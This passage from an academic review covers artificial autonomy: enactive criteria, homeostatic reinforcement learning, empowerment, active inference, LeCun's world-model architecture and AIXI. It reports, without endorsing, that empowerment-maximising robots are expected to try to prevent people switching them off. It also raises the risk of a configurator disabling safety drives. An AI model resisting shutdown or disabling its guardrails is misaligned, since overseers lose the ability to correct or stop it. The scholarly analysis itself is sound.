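Soto and Sonnenschein also require a history, arguing that organisms come from earlier organisms, whereas flames can appear spontaneously. Constitutive theorists who judge a system by what sustains it now have no reason to accept this condition, since it would exclude a self-maintaining cell assembled by a chemist.

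### The Turing machine that meets the criteria

In *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* (2017), Villalobos and Dewhurst argue that a physical Turing machine can satisfy the enactive approach's own conditions for autonomy. They take these conditions from enactivists' descriptions of the nervous system, which Evan Thompson presents as autonomous because what an animal senses and how it moves depend on each other.

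They start with a thermostat. If its sensor is in one house and its radiator in another, the sensor affects the radiator but the radiator doesn't affect the sensor. If both are in the same house, the radiator warms the air around the sensor, which closes the circuit. A closed circuit has no natural entrance or exit, so it has inputs and outputs only for an observer who decides where to cut it. A Turing machine also forms a closed circuit if one treats the tape as its environment, as Turing did when he modelled the machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. What the machine writes depends on what it reads, and what it reads next depends on what it has written and where it has moved. Breaking the circuit would require making the machine read from one tape and write on another.

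The second condition is self-determination, meaning that outside events can trigger changes in a system but cannot determine what those changes are. Villalobos and Dewhurst trace this idea to Maturana, who illustrated it with household machines. Pressing a button starts a tape recorder, but the recorder's construction determines what happens next. Similarly, when reading a 0, one Turing machine may write a 1 while another moves on, depending on how each is built.

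To address precariousness, Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical fuel and computes how to find more. Its computations and its energy supply therefore depend on each other. They say only that this arrangement would be precarious to some degree, "or something close to that", and do not claim that the machine would have goals. They aimed to show that autonomy and computation are compatible.

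The argument succeeds against the way enactivists have sometimes described closure. If a loop through the environment is enough, then a thermostat has closure, and Di Paolo and Thompson cannot have meant that. Their procedure identifies which processes would stop without which others, and a thermostat's sensor still works when the radiator is broken. Maturana applied self-determination to every physical system, so even a marble table meets that condition, and it cannot distinguish autonomous systems from others. Estrada (2018), in *Conscious enactive computation*, tries to strengthen the proposal by pointing to the closed paths that simple automata follow through their possible states. But any deterministic machine with a finite number of states will eventually repeat itself if it receives no input, so these paths are too common to help.

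The fuel-seeking machine is a better candidate, but Montévil and Mossio's distinction shows where it falls short. Fuelling and computation are processes that keep each other going. The constraints are the circuits, wheels and fuel tank, and nothing in the machine builds or repairs them. The machine is therefore closed in the way a candle flame is. If it runs out of fuel, it stops but stays intact, and will start again when someone fills the tank.

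The result therefore shows that some published criteria are too weak, but not that computers are autonomous or that they could never be. A machine could have closure of constraints with an ordinary computer as its controller if its computations also guided tools that replaced its worn circuits, and if those tools could make and mend one another. The circuits and tools would then depend on each other. Such a machine would need something close to a self-sufficient factory inside it. A program alone could not qualify, because the relevant constraints are physical, but it could be part of a system that did.

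### Three theories from 2026

In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson argue that much of the confusion comes from using one word for several conditions. They separate four:

- **Autonomy**: the system regenerates its own constraints while taking in matter from outside.
- **Goal-directedness**: its activity tends to keep it viable.
- **Agency**: it anticipates, and adjusts its dealings with the environment in the light of what may happen.
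- **Open-endedness**: it can rebuild the variables, senses and norms that define what it will need in future.

López-Díaz and Gershenson start from Hofmeyr's model and delete its relations one at a time to see which abilities remain. The resulting weaker systems cannot all be ranked in a single order, because two of them may each lack something the other has. Time is essential to the theory. A diagram of closure shows everything depending on everything else at once, but in a real cell each part acts, decays and returns at its own pace. They hold that this unfolding in time also gives a closed system a primitive form of anticipation.

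The scheme helps with cases that a single concept handles badly. A flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all return to a stable state, but a thermostat's norm comes from its user, while a cell's comes from its own upkeep. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not treat such internal purpose as enough to separate every organism from every possible machine, and they want experiments to decide individual cases. Engineers may find the scheme too narrow because it ties all four conditions to biological viability. A robot that plans several steps ahead clearly anticipates, but under this scheme it is an agent only if its anticipation serves an organisation that it regenerates.

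Busseniers and colleagues (2026) object to treating maintenance as central to autonomy. They define autonomy as a system's capacity to generate constraints that shape how it generates further constraints, and they extend closure to systems that keep producing new constraints. On their account, a system that only preserves itself is a static version of an autonomous one. This definition suits people better than one that makes survival the only aim, because people's goals change over a lifetime.

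Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations*, leave self-maintenance out entirely. They want to know when the causes of a system's actions lie inside it, and they doubt that circles of cause and effect can answer this, because such a circle has no identifiable starting point. They therefore combine causation with constitution, the relation between a mechanism and the parts that make it up. Their smallest example has four lines, where := means "causes the value of" from right to left:

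*b* := *F*(*a*)

*c*₀ := *G*(*b*)

*c*₁ := *H*(*b*)

*F* consists of *c*₀ and *c*₁

An outside cause *a* acts through the mechanism *F* to produce *b*. Then *b* changes *c*₀ and *c*₁, the two parts that make up *F*, and so changes *F* itself. The system includes everything on the two loops that run from *F* through *b* and back. It excludes *a*, because nothing on the loops affects *a*, so the boundary follows from the equations. *F* needs at least two parts because if it had only one, *F* could not change without that part changing, and it would make no sense to say that *F* also caused the part to change. This is a familiar problem in the philosophy of mind.

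This definition answers a question that Bertschinger and colleagues had left open, because it derives the boundary from the relations instead of assuming it. It is also easy to satisfy: a thermostat that adjusts both its target temperature and its sensitivity according to its own past output has the required form, and Ashby's homeostat, which changed its own circuit settings, roughly has it too. Ohmura and colleagues can accept this because they set out to define self-determination, not life. But a computer can then be self-determining in their sense even if engineers make and maintain every part of it.

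## Machines with built-in needs and drives (2005–2026)

A battery gauge can send a robot to its charger, but Froese and Ziemke objected that such a signal means "hunger" only to the people who read its label. Some researchers have looked for goals that depend more closely on a machine's own condition, proposing machines that keep their internal variables near the best values, keep their options open, or stay in the states where one would expect to find them. These goals are not tasks in the usual sense, but a constitutive theorist would still ask who chose the quantity that the machine regulates, whether failure would end the machine's existence, and whether the machine rebuilds any of its own parts.

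### Reward as the relief of a need

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The designer normally decides what earns the reward, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead derive the reward from the state of the body. They revive and formalise the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger.

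Let *h*ᵢ be the current value of a bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, and *s*ᵢ its set point, the best value for the animal. The drive *D* measures how far the whole body, in state *H*, is from its set points:

*D*(*H*) = (Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)¹ᐟᵐ

If an outcome changes the variables by *K*, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

When *m* and *n* are both 2, the drive is the straight-line distance. Suppose an animal is 6 units short of energy and 8 short of water. Its drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. A meal that supplies 6 units of energy reduces the drive to 8, so the reward is 2. If the animal were hungry but not thirsty, the same meal would give a reward of 6. If it needed nothing, the meal would push its energy 6 units past the set point, and the reward would be −6. The value of food thus depends on the whole state of the body, and Keramati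 and Gutkin cite evidence that animals behave this way. Hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour.

They prove that an agent that collects the most reward also stays closest to its set points over time, provided that it values early rewards more than late ones. Without this discounting, a later fall in drive would cancel any earlier rise, so total reward would depend only on the first and last states. An agent could then take a nearly fatal detour without lowering its total reward.

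Agents of this kind can act before their internal state deviates from normal. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals were given a distinctive signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up in advance reduced the total deviation from normal temperature. So adaptivity, at least as a pattern of behaviour, does not require a system that produces itself.

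Keramati and Gutkin treat an animal's set points as products of evolution, whereas a programmer types in a robot's. They also discuss a rival theory, in which the body stores no set point and a variable settles where opposing processes balance, as water in a leaking bath settles where inflow equals outflow. They argue that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. But the difference matters for the dispute about autonomy, because a balance point follows from how the body works, while a stored number may come from anywhere. Since the drive formula fits both cases, a machine that uses it could have either kind of goal.

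The formula also contains no point at which the agent dies. Keramati and Gutkin started a simulated agent 30 units from its set point and let it move up or down for a million trials, and it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. This is a good result for a theory of how animals avoid danger without first experiencing it. But if an agent ended up 400 units away, its drive would only be larger.

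Yoshida and colleagues report that researchers have since extended the approach to camera images, continuous movement and physical robots. In one simulation, an agent had to reach food to regulate its internal state, and it learned to move its whole body as a side effect. They say the framework does not rely on a reward system defined outside the agent's body. The reward comes from internal variables, but the designer still chooses which variables count and their best values. An earlier note on motivated agents called this internal imposition.

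### Bodies that can come to harm

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, complain that researchers who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leave open the question "whose goals?" They want machines to have self-preservation as a goal of their own, and they think this requires a body that can come to harm, not just a number in memory.

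A metal robot whose owners keep it in working order has little reason to look after itself. Man and Damasio therefore suggest soft materials with embedded sensors. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* gives the example of a robot that would detect and repair a cut in its skin that threatens the parts inside. Man and Damasio expect such a robot's basic goals to be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed". *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines vulnerability more exactly, as a feedback loop in which the state of the body affects the agent's ability to regulate that state. A starving predator, for example, may become too weak to hunt. Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula does not include this effect.

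Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried to create such a circle in software. Their neural network learns to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits can alter its learning rate, which controls how much each new example changes the network. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. Once every 100 images, the network can accept or reject the current digit's effect. The program tests the old and changed rates on the most recent images and adopts the change if it improves accuracy.

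With stable labels, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. Man and colleagues then repeatedly swapped the labels of randomly chosen pairs of digits, so every image of a zero might now be labelled a nine. With one swap every 100 images (500 per pass through the data), the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. A third network, whose learning rate changed at random, quickly went wrong, and its results varied widely from run to run. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with standard methods for adjusting the learning rate, so it may have no advantage over them.

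Man and colleagues criticise earlier robots, including Di Paolo's, for regulating arbitrary values that designers had labelled "homeostatic". A similar criticism applies to their own network. It changes its learning rate whenever this helps it match labels that people supplied, so its goal is still accuracy by those people's standard. They also say that misclassifying a digit can lead the network to mispredict the digit's effect on it. In their published pseudocode, however, the learning rate changes according to the network's classification of the digit, not the true label, so the predicted effect always occurs. A bad learning rate also makes the network learn badly but does not destroy it.

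The soft robot is a more serious candidate. Vernon, Lowe and colleagues explain in *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (2015) that living things are delicate, so they must avoid or repair damage, and that their processes run down without a supply of energy or matter. A robot that mended its own skin would solve part of the damage problem itself. If the skin also protected the mending mechanism, each would help to maintain the other, as a cell's membrane and its internal reactions do. The loop would be small, because the robot's motors, sensors and power supply would still come from a factory. But failure could destroy this robot, and what counted as damage would depend on its physical construction as well as on a number chosen by a programmer.

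### Keeping options open

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a goal in 2005 that has no set points at all. They called it empowerment. It measures how much an agent's actions could affect what its sensors later detect:

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*S*ₜ₊₁; *A*ₜ)

Here *s* is the agent's present state, *A*ₜ is its action and *S*ₜ₊₁ is its next sensor reading. The mutual information *I* is the number of bits that the reading reveals about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among the available actions. The agent need not choose in the way that gives the maximum, because empowerment measures its potential influence.

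Suppose an agent lives on a three-by-three grid surrounded by a wall. It can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right, and bumping into a wall leaves it in place. Its sensor reports which square it is on. Since nothing is random, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings it can produce.

| Situation | Possible readings | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
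| Centre square | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 2 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Corner, with extra walls on the open sides | 1 | 0 bits |
| Centre square, with a sensor stuck on one reading | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment moves to the centre, although nobody made the centre its goal. The last row shows that influence the agent cannot detect does not count towards its empowerment.

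Guckelsberger and Salge (2016), in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argue that maximising empowerment can meet the two enactive design principles, which require a system to generate its own identity and to regulate its interactions so as to stay viable. An agent whose existence is precarious must be able to affect its surroundings and sense the results in order to get the energy and materials it needs. They reason that an agent whose empowerment falls to zero cannot recover without outside help, so zero marks the edge of viability. By keeping its empowerment above zero, an agent also preserves its ability to keep it there. They compare this circularity to how an autopoietic system keeps its own organisation constant, and conclude that such an agent has operational closure.

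Guckelsberger and Salge defend adaptivity with the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a strong wind. Near the edge, a gust is more likely to blow it off and leave it unable to act. The agent can therefore treat the edge as worse than the middle before it suffers any damage, and its programmer does not have to define a death state. Guckelsberger and Polani had found in a 2014 simulation that empowerment-maximising agents could keep themselves going when energy was scarce. By the same reasoning, a robot that someone has switched off has no empowerment even if its battery is full, so Guckelsberger and Salge expect a robot with this goal to try to prevent people from switching it off.

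Their claim about closure is too strong. The agent on the grid has no parts to maintain, yet it keeps at least 1.58 bits of empowerment as long as nobody walls it in or breaks its sensor. Zero empowerment is also not a reliable sign that an agent has ceased to exist. A person who faints cannot act or perceive for a moment, but her cells keep maintaining themselves and she usually comes round without help.

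Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximising empowerment does not make an agent's existence precarious. They also acknowledge that they assumed a boundary between agent and world, and that one can calculate empowerment for any boundary an observer draws. They can still claim that if an agent already has to work to keep existing, it could use empowerment to identify which features of its surroundings matter to its existence. This is plausible, but it applies only to agents that already have everything constitutive theorists say robots lack.

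Empowerment is less arbitrary than a set point, because the designer doesn't specify a preferred temperature or battery charge. She still chooses the sensors, the actions and how far ahead the agent looks, and she decides that the agent should maximise empowerment. If she put a minus sign in front of the formula, the agent on the grid would settle in a corner and run just as well there.

The agent also has to predict how each action would change its sensor readings. It normally needs a world model to do this, even if the model covers only its immediate surroundings. Guckelsberger and Salge note that most studies assume the agent has already acquired one. They cite later work suggesting that a neural network can learn from experience to act as if it were maximising empowerment, without an explicit model.

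### Staying in expected states

Keramati and Gutkin connect their drive to a more general quantity called "surprise", the improbability of a state *H*, measured as −ln *p*(*H*). If evolution has confined a species to a narrow range of bodily states, its living members will rarely be far outside that range. They propose that the probability of a state falls exponentially as its drive rises, so that *p*(*H*) is proportional to *e* raised to the power −*D*(*H*). In the earlier example, the meal that reduced the drive from 10 to 8 also moved the animal into a state about 7.4 times as probable, since *e*² ≈ 7.4.

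The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle extends this idea to anything that keeps itself organised. Such a system tends to return to a limited set of states, as a fish stays in water. It cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. But it can calculate and reduce free energy, which is never lower than the surprise. It can do this by revising its internal model to fit its sensations, or by acting to bring about the sensations it expects, which is called active inference.

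The principle needs a boundary between the system and everything else, and its supporters use a Markov blanket. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* defines it with three sets of states, *μ* inside the system, *η* outside it and *b* in the blanket between them:

*p*(*η*, *μ* | *b*) = *p*(*η* | *b*) *p*(*μ* | *b*)

Anyone who knows the state of a system's Markov blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. The blanket includes sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the system, and active states, through which the system affects its surroundings. *Multiscale integration* describes the blanket as a thing's "existential boundary" and gives a cell's membrane as an example. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Markov blankets of life* that every living system has a Markov blanket and that nested blankets can model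 autonomy.

Tom Froese, who helped formulate the two enactive principles, later joined an attempt to state them in these terms. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) want to design artificial agents that are the source of their own values. They think the free energy principle could supply the mathematics and the enactive approach could explain why anything matters to the agent.

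They accept that the principle alone covers far too much. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can come to swing in step, and one can describe each as inferring the other's movement. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. In what they call adaptive active inference, a system compares possible courses of action and selects the one with the lowest expected free energy, thereby weighing how well each would satisfy its preferences against how much it would learn. Tschantz and colleagues had simulated a bacterium that chose in this way between swimming straight ahead and tumbling to find a new direction. It tumbled until it no longer learned enough to make tumbling worthwhile, and then swam when it expected the food concentration to rise.

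Kiverstein and colleagues trace an agent's values to self-sustaining habits. They give each process in a network its own Markov blanket. Process A enables process B if A's active states keep B's sensory states within the range that B needs, and B may do the same for A. If all the processes support one another in this way, the network keeps itself going, and things matter to the agent because they affect its habits. Kiverstein and colleagues argue this informally and leave formal models to future research. They also admit that most existing models fix in advance which courses of action the agent can consider.

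Critics reply that a system can have a Markov blanket that it did nothing to produce. Suppose heat can pass between a house and the street only through the walls. Anyone who knows how warm the walls have been learns nothing more about the temperature indoors from a thermometer in the street. The walls are therefore a Markov blanket, but builders put them up. Kiverstein and colleagues discuss two versions of this objection. Kathryn Nave argued that organisms replace their material almost constantly, so a modeller must know how an organism is organised before she can say where its blanket is. Vicente Raja and colleagues pointed out that a cell's activity produces its membrane, whereas the internal states of a cognitive system do not produce its Markov blanket.

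Kiverstein and colleagues answer that they model self-production through the way the processes enable one another. This account is better than one that relies on the blanket alone, but it means the blanket does not explain self-production. Mutual support is not enough either. In a cold place, a battery can power a heater that keeps the battery warm enough to work. Each keeps the other within its usual range, but neither builds or repairs the other. To exclude this case, the account must add precariousness. A low probability does not express precariousness, because a pebble also stays in highly probable states without having to do anything to remain a pebble.

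Other critics doubt that the mathematics suits agents at all. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues argued that it applies only when a system and its environment affect each other symmetrically, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency requires an asymmetry. Di Paolo and colleagues objected that a system that always returns to the same states retains no trace of its history, while organisms develop and learn. Kiverstein and colleagues replied that an agent that balances exploration against safety never settles into one state for long, and that real systems can temporarily violate the assumptions of a model that describes them well on average. This is a fair defence of an idealised model, but if the blanket is partly an idealisation, finding one in a model is weak evidence that the system produces its own boundary.

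Kiverstein and colleagues offer the simulated bacterium as a model of sensorimotor autonomy, not biological autonomy. A real bacterium uses the food it reaches to rebuild itself, but reaching food repairs nothing in the program.

### A design that leaves the question open

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, combines all of these ideas in one architecture, with assistive robots among its intended uses. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, which in a machine might include energy, heat, motor strain, or uncertainty about its predictions. A homeostatic module keeps these variables within preferred ranges, an allostatic module anticipates threats to them, and an enactive module explores to learn how the machine's actions affect the world and its internal state.

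The homeostatic module can change the reward as follows:

*r* = *r*(task) − *λc*

The penalty *c* grows as the internal variables leave their ranges, and *λ* sets its weight relative to the task reward. Candia-Rivera suggests that success at the task may then not make up for severe internal instability. Subtracting the penalty does not guarantee this by itself. If the task reward is 10, the penalty is 4 and *λ* is 1, the robot still gains 6 by damaging itself. His design therefore also includes a layer that puts stability ahead of exploration whenever the internal variables approach their limits.

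The designer sets each variable's range and importance, much like the fixed "intrinsic cost" in Yann LeCun's proposed architecture for autonomous machines. Some of these choices are less arbitrary than the permitted firing ranges in Iizuka and Di Paolo's light-seeking robot, because an overheated motor may really fail.

Candia-Rivera takes no side on whether such a machine would be autonomous. He says someone who ties autonomy to metabolism can see the design as an engineering analogue of bodily regulation, a more moderate enactivist as a step towards synthetic autonomy, and a functionalist as a specification of autonomy itself. He does not attribute existential concern to artificial systems.

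He proposes to test the architecture by removing one or two modules at a time and exposing each version to disturbances, unfamiliar conditions and costly exploration. He predicts that the full version will do best when a task requires stability, adaptation and exploration together. These tests measure behavioural autonomy, and a robot could pass them all without having made or repaired any of its own parts. Its modules could make it rest a strained motor, but a technician would have to replace the motor once it wore out.

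## World models with goals supplied by a designer (2018–2026)

Researchers who build needs into machines want a machine's goals to depend on its own condition. A larger group of AI researchers leaves the goals to the designer and concentrates on knowledge. They reason that a machine that knew enough about how the world works could work out how to reach almost any goal, including goals nobody had in mind when it was trained. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what would happen next in a video game. They then trained a small controller entirely on the network's predictions, and the controller could still play the real game. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later designed a whole agent around such a model.

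### LeCun's architecture

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, attributes this to what the teenager already knows about the world. She can predict that taking a bend too fast is dangerous, whereas a machine that learns by trial and error may have to skid thousands of times to learn this. He proposes an agent with the following modules, counting the two parts of the cost module separately.

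| Module | What it does | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the state of the world from sensor readings | Learning |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what proposed actions would lead to | Learning |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores how bad a state is at that moment | The designer, permanently |
| Critic | Predicts later intrinsic costs | Learning from stored costs |
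| Actor | Proposes actions and improves them | Search and learned habits |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | The agent's operation |
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for a task and sets subgoals | Left open |

The agent acts so as to keep its total cost low. For a state *s*, the total is

*C*(*s*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ *IC*ᵢ(*s*) + Σⱼ *v*ⱼ *TC*ⱼ(*s*)

Each *IC*ᵢ is a fixed drive, and each *TC*ⱼ is a trainable term of the critic. The configurator adjusts the weights *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ to direct the agent towards different subgoals.

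Suppose a warehouse robot has to take a box to a door. One fixed drive penalises a hot motor, and the configurator has set a critic term that falls as the box gets closer to the door. A planning episode has seven steps.

1. Perception estimates the current state from the cameras.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as driving straight up a steep ramp.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action.
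4. The cost module scores the predicted states. If the motor would overheat near the top, the scores might be 1, 2 and 9, a total of 12.
5. The actor changes the sequence to reduce the total, and may arrive at a longer, flatter route that scores 3, 3 and 3. All the modules are differentiable, meaning that the robot can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, or the first few, and begins again with a new observation.
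7. The memory stores the states and costs, so that the critic can learn from them.

Planning like this is slow, and the agent can plan only one task at a time because it has only one world model. LeCun therefore lets it train a quick policy to imitate the results of its planning. After enough trips, the robot could take the flat route without planning it.

The critic learns by comparing its prediction for a past state with the intrinsic cost that the agent recorded later. It can then score a state as bad before any harm occurs, so such an agent would have adaptivity, at least as a pattern of behaviour. LeCun compares the critic's anticipation to fear and expects that such machines will inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. Froese and Ziemke's objection to a signal labelled "thirst" applies equally if the critic's score is labelled "fear".

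LeCun says that intrinsic objectives, rather than hard-wired programs or external rewards, should drive behaviour. He calls them intrinsic because the machine carries them inside it, but in the autonomy debate they count as extrinsic because a designer chooses them. They could include avoiding heat, keeping the battery charged, standing upright, seeking human company and finding human pain unpleasant. He wants the intrinsic cost, which encodes these objectives, to be fixed so that not even the designer can alter it and the agent cannot change it by learning, because the agent might otherwise drift towards bad behaviour.

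The configurator complicates this permanence, since setting a weight *u*ᵢ to zero would switch off its drive. LeCun recognises the risk and suggests limiting the configurator to simple adjustments of the fixed drives, which may include safety guardrails. He calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a task into subgoals. If it learned to do so, the agent would choose many of its own intermediate aims, but each would still serve a cost function that somebody else had defined.

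### What the systems built so far can do

LeCun's world models use a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and can leave out details that are hard to predict. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate other cars but not the position of every leaf on the trees. The first large robotic result came in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), it learned from over a million hours of internet video and only 62 hours of robot data, and could then control a robot arm even though none of the data came from that arm. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI.

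Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. To give the robot a goal, they moved the arm through a preset motion, placed the object by hand where the arm could grasp it, and photographed the result. The planner then searched for actions whose predicted outcome was closest to that photograph in the model's internal code. The largest model succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts to grasp an object, 50 per cent of attempts to lift one, and 27 per cent of attempts to pick one up and put it elsewhere. Models below 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. Planning took several seconds even on multiple processors.

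A later system did better on a different arm and different tasks. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reports 85 successes in 100 trials when an operator supplied a goal image, compared with 60 for a standard method trained on the same data. With a typed instruction and no image, the arm succeeded 94 times. It also completed 11 of 15 series of four typed instructions. The arm stopped when its own scores indicated that it had finished, then waited for someone to type the next instruction. A human judge agreed with its stopping point in most trials.

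These robots are less ambitious than the 2022 proposal, with perception, a world model and a planner but no lasting drives. Their cost function measures only how far a predicted outcome is from the goal a person has just supplied. The main attraction of this design is that the goal can be changed while the model stays the same, so a single model can serve goals that nobody specified during training. *LeWAM* (2026) adds LeCun's other way of acting by training one model both to plan and to produce actions directly.

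*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, tested his idea of planning at several levels. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze to reach a position shown in a goal image. The top level planned towards the goal in large steps, and the first state it predicted became a subgoal for the middle level. The middle level then set a subgoal in the same way for the bottom level, which moved the legs. A planner with one level succeeded in 18 per cent of attempts, and one with three levels in 73 per cent. The robot set its own subgoals, which is executive autonomy in Castelfranchi's sense, but it derived all of them from the supplied image.

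The higher levels learned to represent the robot's place in the maze and ignore the position of its legs, because legs move too quickly to predict far ahead. The same bias towards predictable features caused a failure when Zhang and colleagues trained the model on videos of real robots in many different rooms. The room stays the same throughout a video, so the model encoded the room and left out the robot, and its plans became useless. The researchers fixed this by also training the model to infer the action that led from one state to the next. This kept the robot in the model without giving the system needs, which an enactivist could say it must have to have any basis for deciding what matters. The hierarchy then improved planning on recorded videos of real robots, but Zhang and colleagues had not yet used it to control one.

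### Does competence require a model?

Rodney Brooks's robots did without world models, which raises the question of whether LeCun's central module is necessary. A theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, seems to settle the question. It concerns a system in some state *s* and a regulator that makes a response *r*. The state and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. They proved that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so that *r* = *h*(*s*) for some function *h*, and they regarded this function as a model of the system.

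The theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. Suppose a cellar stays at 12 degrees in all weather as long as its door is shut. The best regulator always keeps the door shut, which satisfies the theorem even though this response contains no information about the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *General agents contain world models*, and deny that a fixed rule for responding is meaningful evidence of a model. Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, because a heating system that reliably let the pipes freeze would score as well as one that reliably kept the house warm.

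Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result by considering agents that can reach many different goals. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in;
- every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities never change;
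- the agent has at least two possible actions, and its choice depends only on its goal and on what has happened so far;
- for every goal with up to *n* successive subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Anyone who can observe how such an agent would act on different goals can then calculate an estimate *P̂* whose error is limited by

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

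Suppose an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.5), and an event has a probability of 0.5. If the agent can manage goals with 101 subgoals, the estimate of that probability is within 0.1 of the true value. With 401 subgoals, it is within 0.05. Even an agent that often fails must therefore contain accurate information about its environment if it does reasonably well on long tasks.

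In the proof, a tester offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens seven times out of ten. The tester asks it to push the door ten times and lets it choose between two goals: that the door opens more than *r* times, or that it opens at most *r* times. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. If *r* is 6, the first goal has a 65 per cent chance of success, so a capable robot chooses it. If *r* is 7, the chance falls to 38 per cent and the robot switches to the second goal. The tester can infer from this switch that the door opens about seven times in ten. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the tester can reconstruct the whole model without looking inside the robot.

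Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that are less general, cannot see everything, or act partly at random.

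Richens and colleagues also proved an exception to their main theorem, which is that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model. Brooks's can-collecting robot Herbert is not a counterexample to the theorem either, because it had one routine and could not take on new goals. Brooks was therefore right about Herbert, but he was wrong if he meant that the approach would extend to every kind of intelligence. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that someone could extract a model from the agent's behaviour, and the agent might never use that model to plan.

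The theorem also applies whether the agent learned its model or an engineer installed it. The tester supplies the goals, and the proof requires an agent that will pursue any goal it is given. A bacterium swims towards sugar and can't be given a different goal, so the proof doesn't apply to it in this form. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death might force animals to solve tasks at the first attempt, and so to acquire a model. If so, precariousness would help to explain why organisms have world models, although an engineer could require the same competence of a machine whose existence was never at risk.

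### A reward and a boundary fixed in advance

Marcus Hutter took the design to its limit in 2000 with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. It knows nothing about its environment at the start, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It gives each program *q* a weight of 2^−ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, so a 20-bit program counts eight times as much as a 23-bit one. The value of a plan is

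*V* = Σ_*q* 2^−ℓ(*q*) × (the total reward *q* would return if AIXI followed the plan)

AIXI takes the first action of the best plan and recalculates after the next observation. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which will finish. Researchers use it as a theoretical standard for agents that learn everything except their goal.

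A designer defines both AIXI's reward and the boundary between AIXI and its environment. Actions go out through one channel, observations and rewards come in through another, and AIXI's own workings are not part of the environment it models. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter examined what death could mean for such an agent in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). If death means receiving no reward forever, AIXI avoids it when the rewards it expects are positive and seeks it when they are negative. A designer could therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one by subtracting the same amount from every reward, a change that would not affect the behaviour of an agent that could not die. This illustrates Jonas's point that a machine can serve a purpose without having any stake in its own existence.

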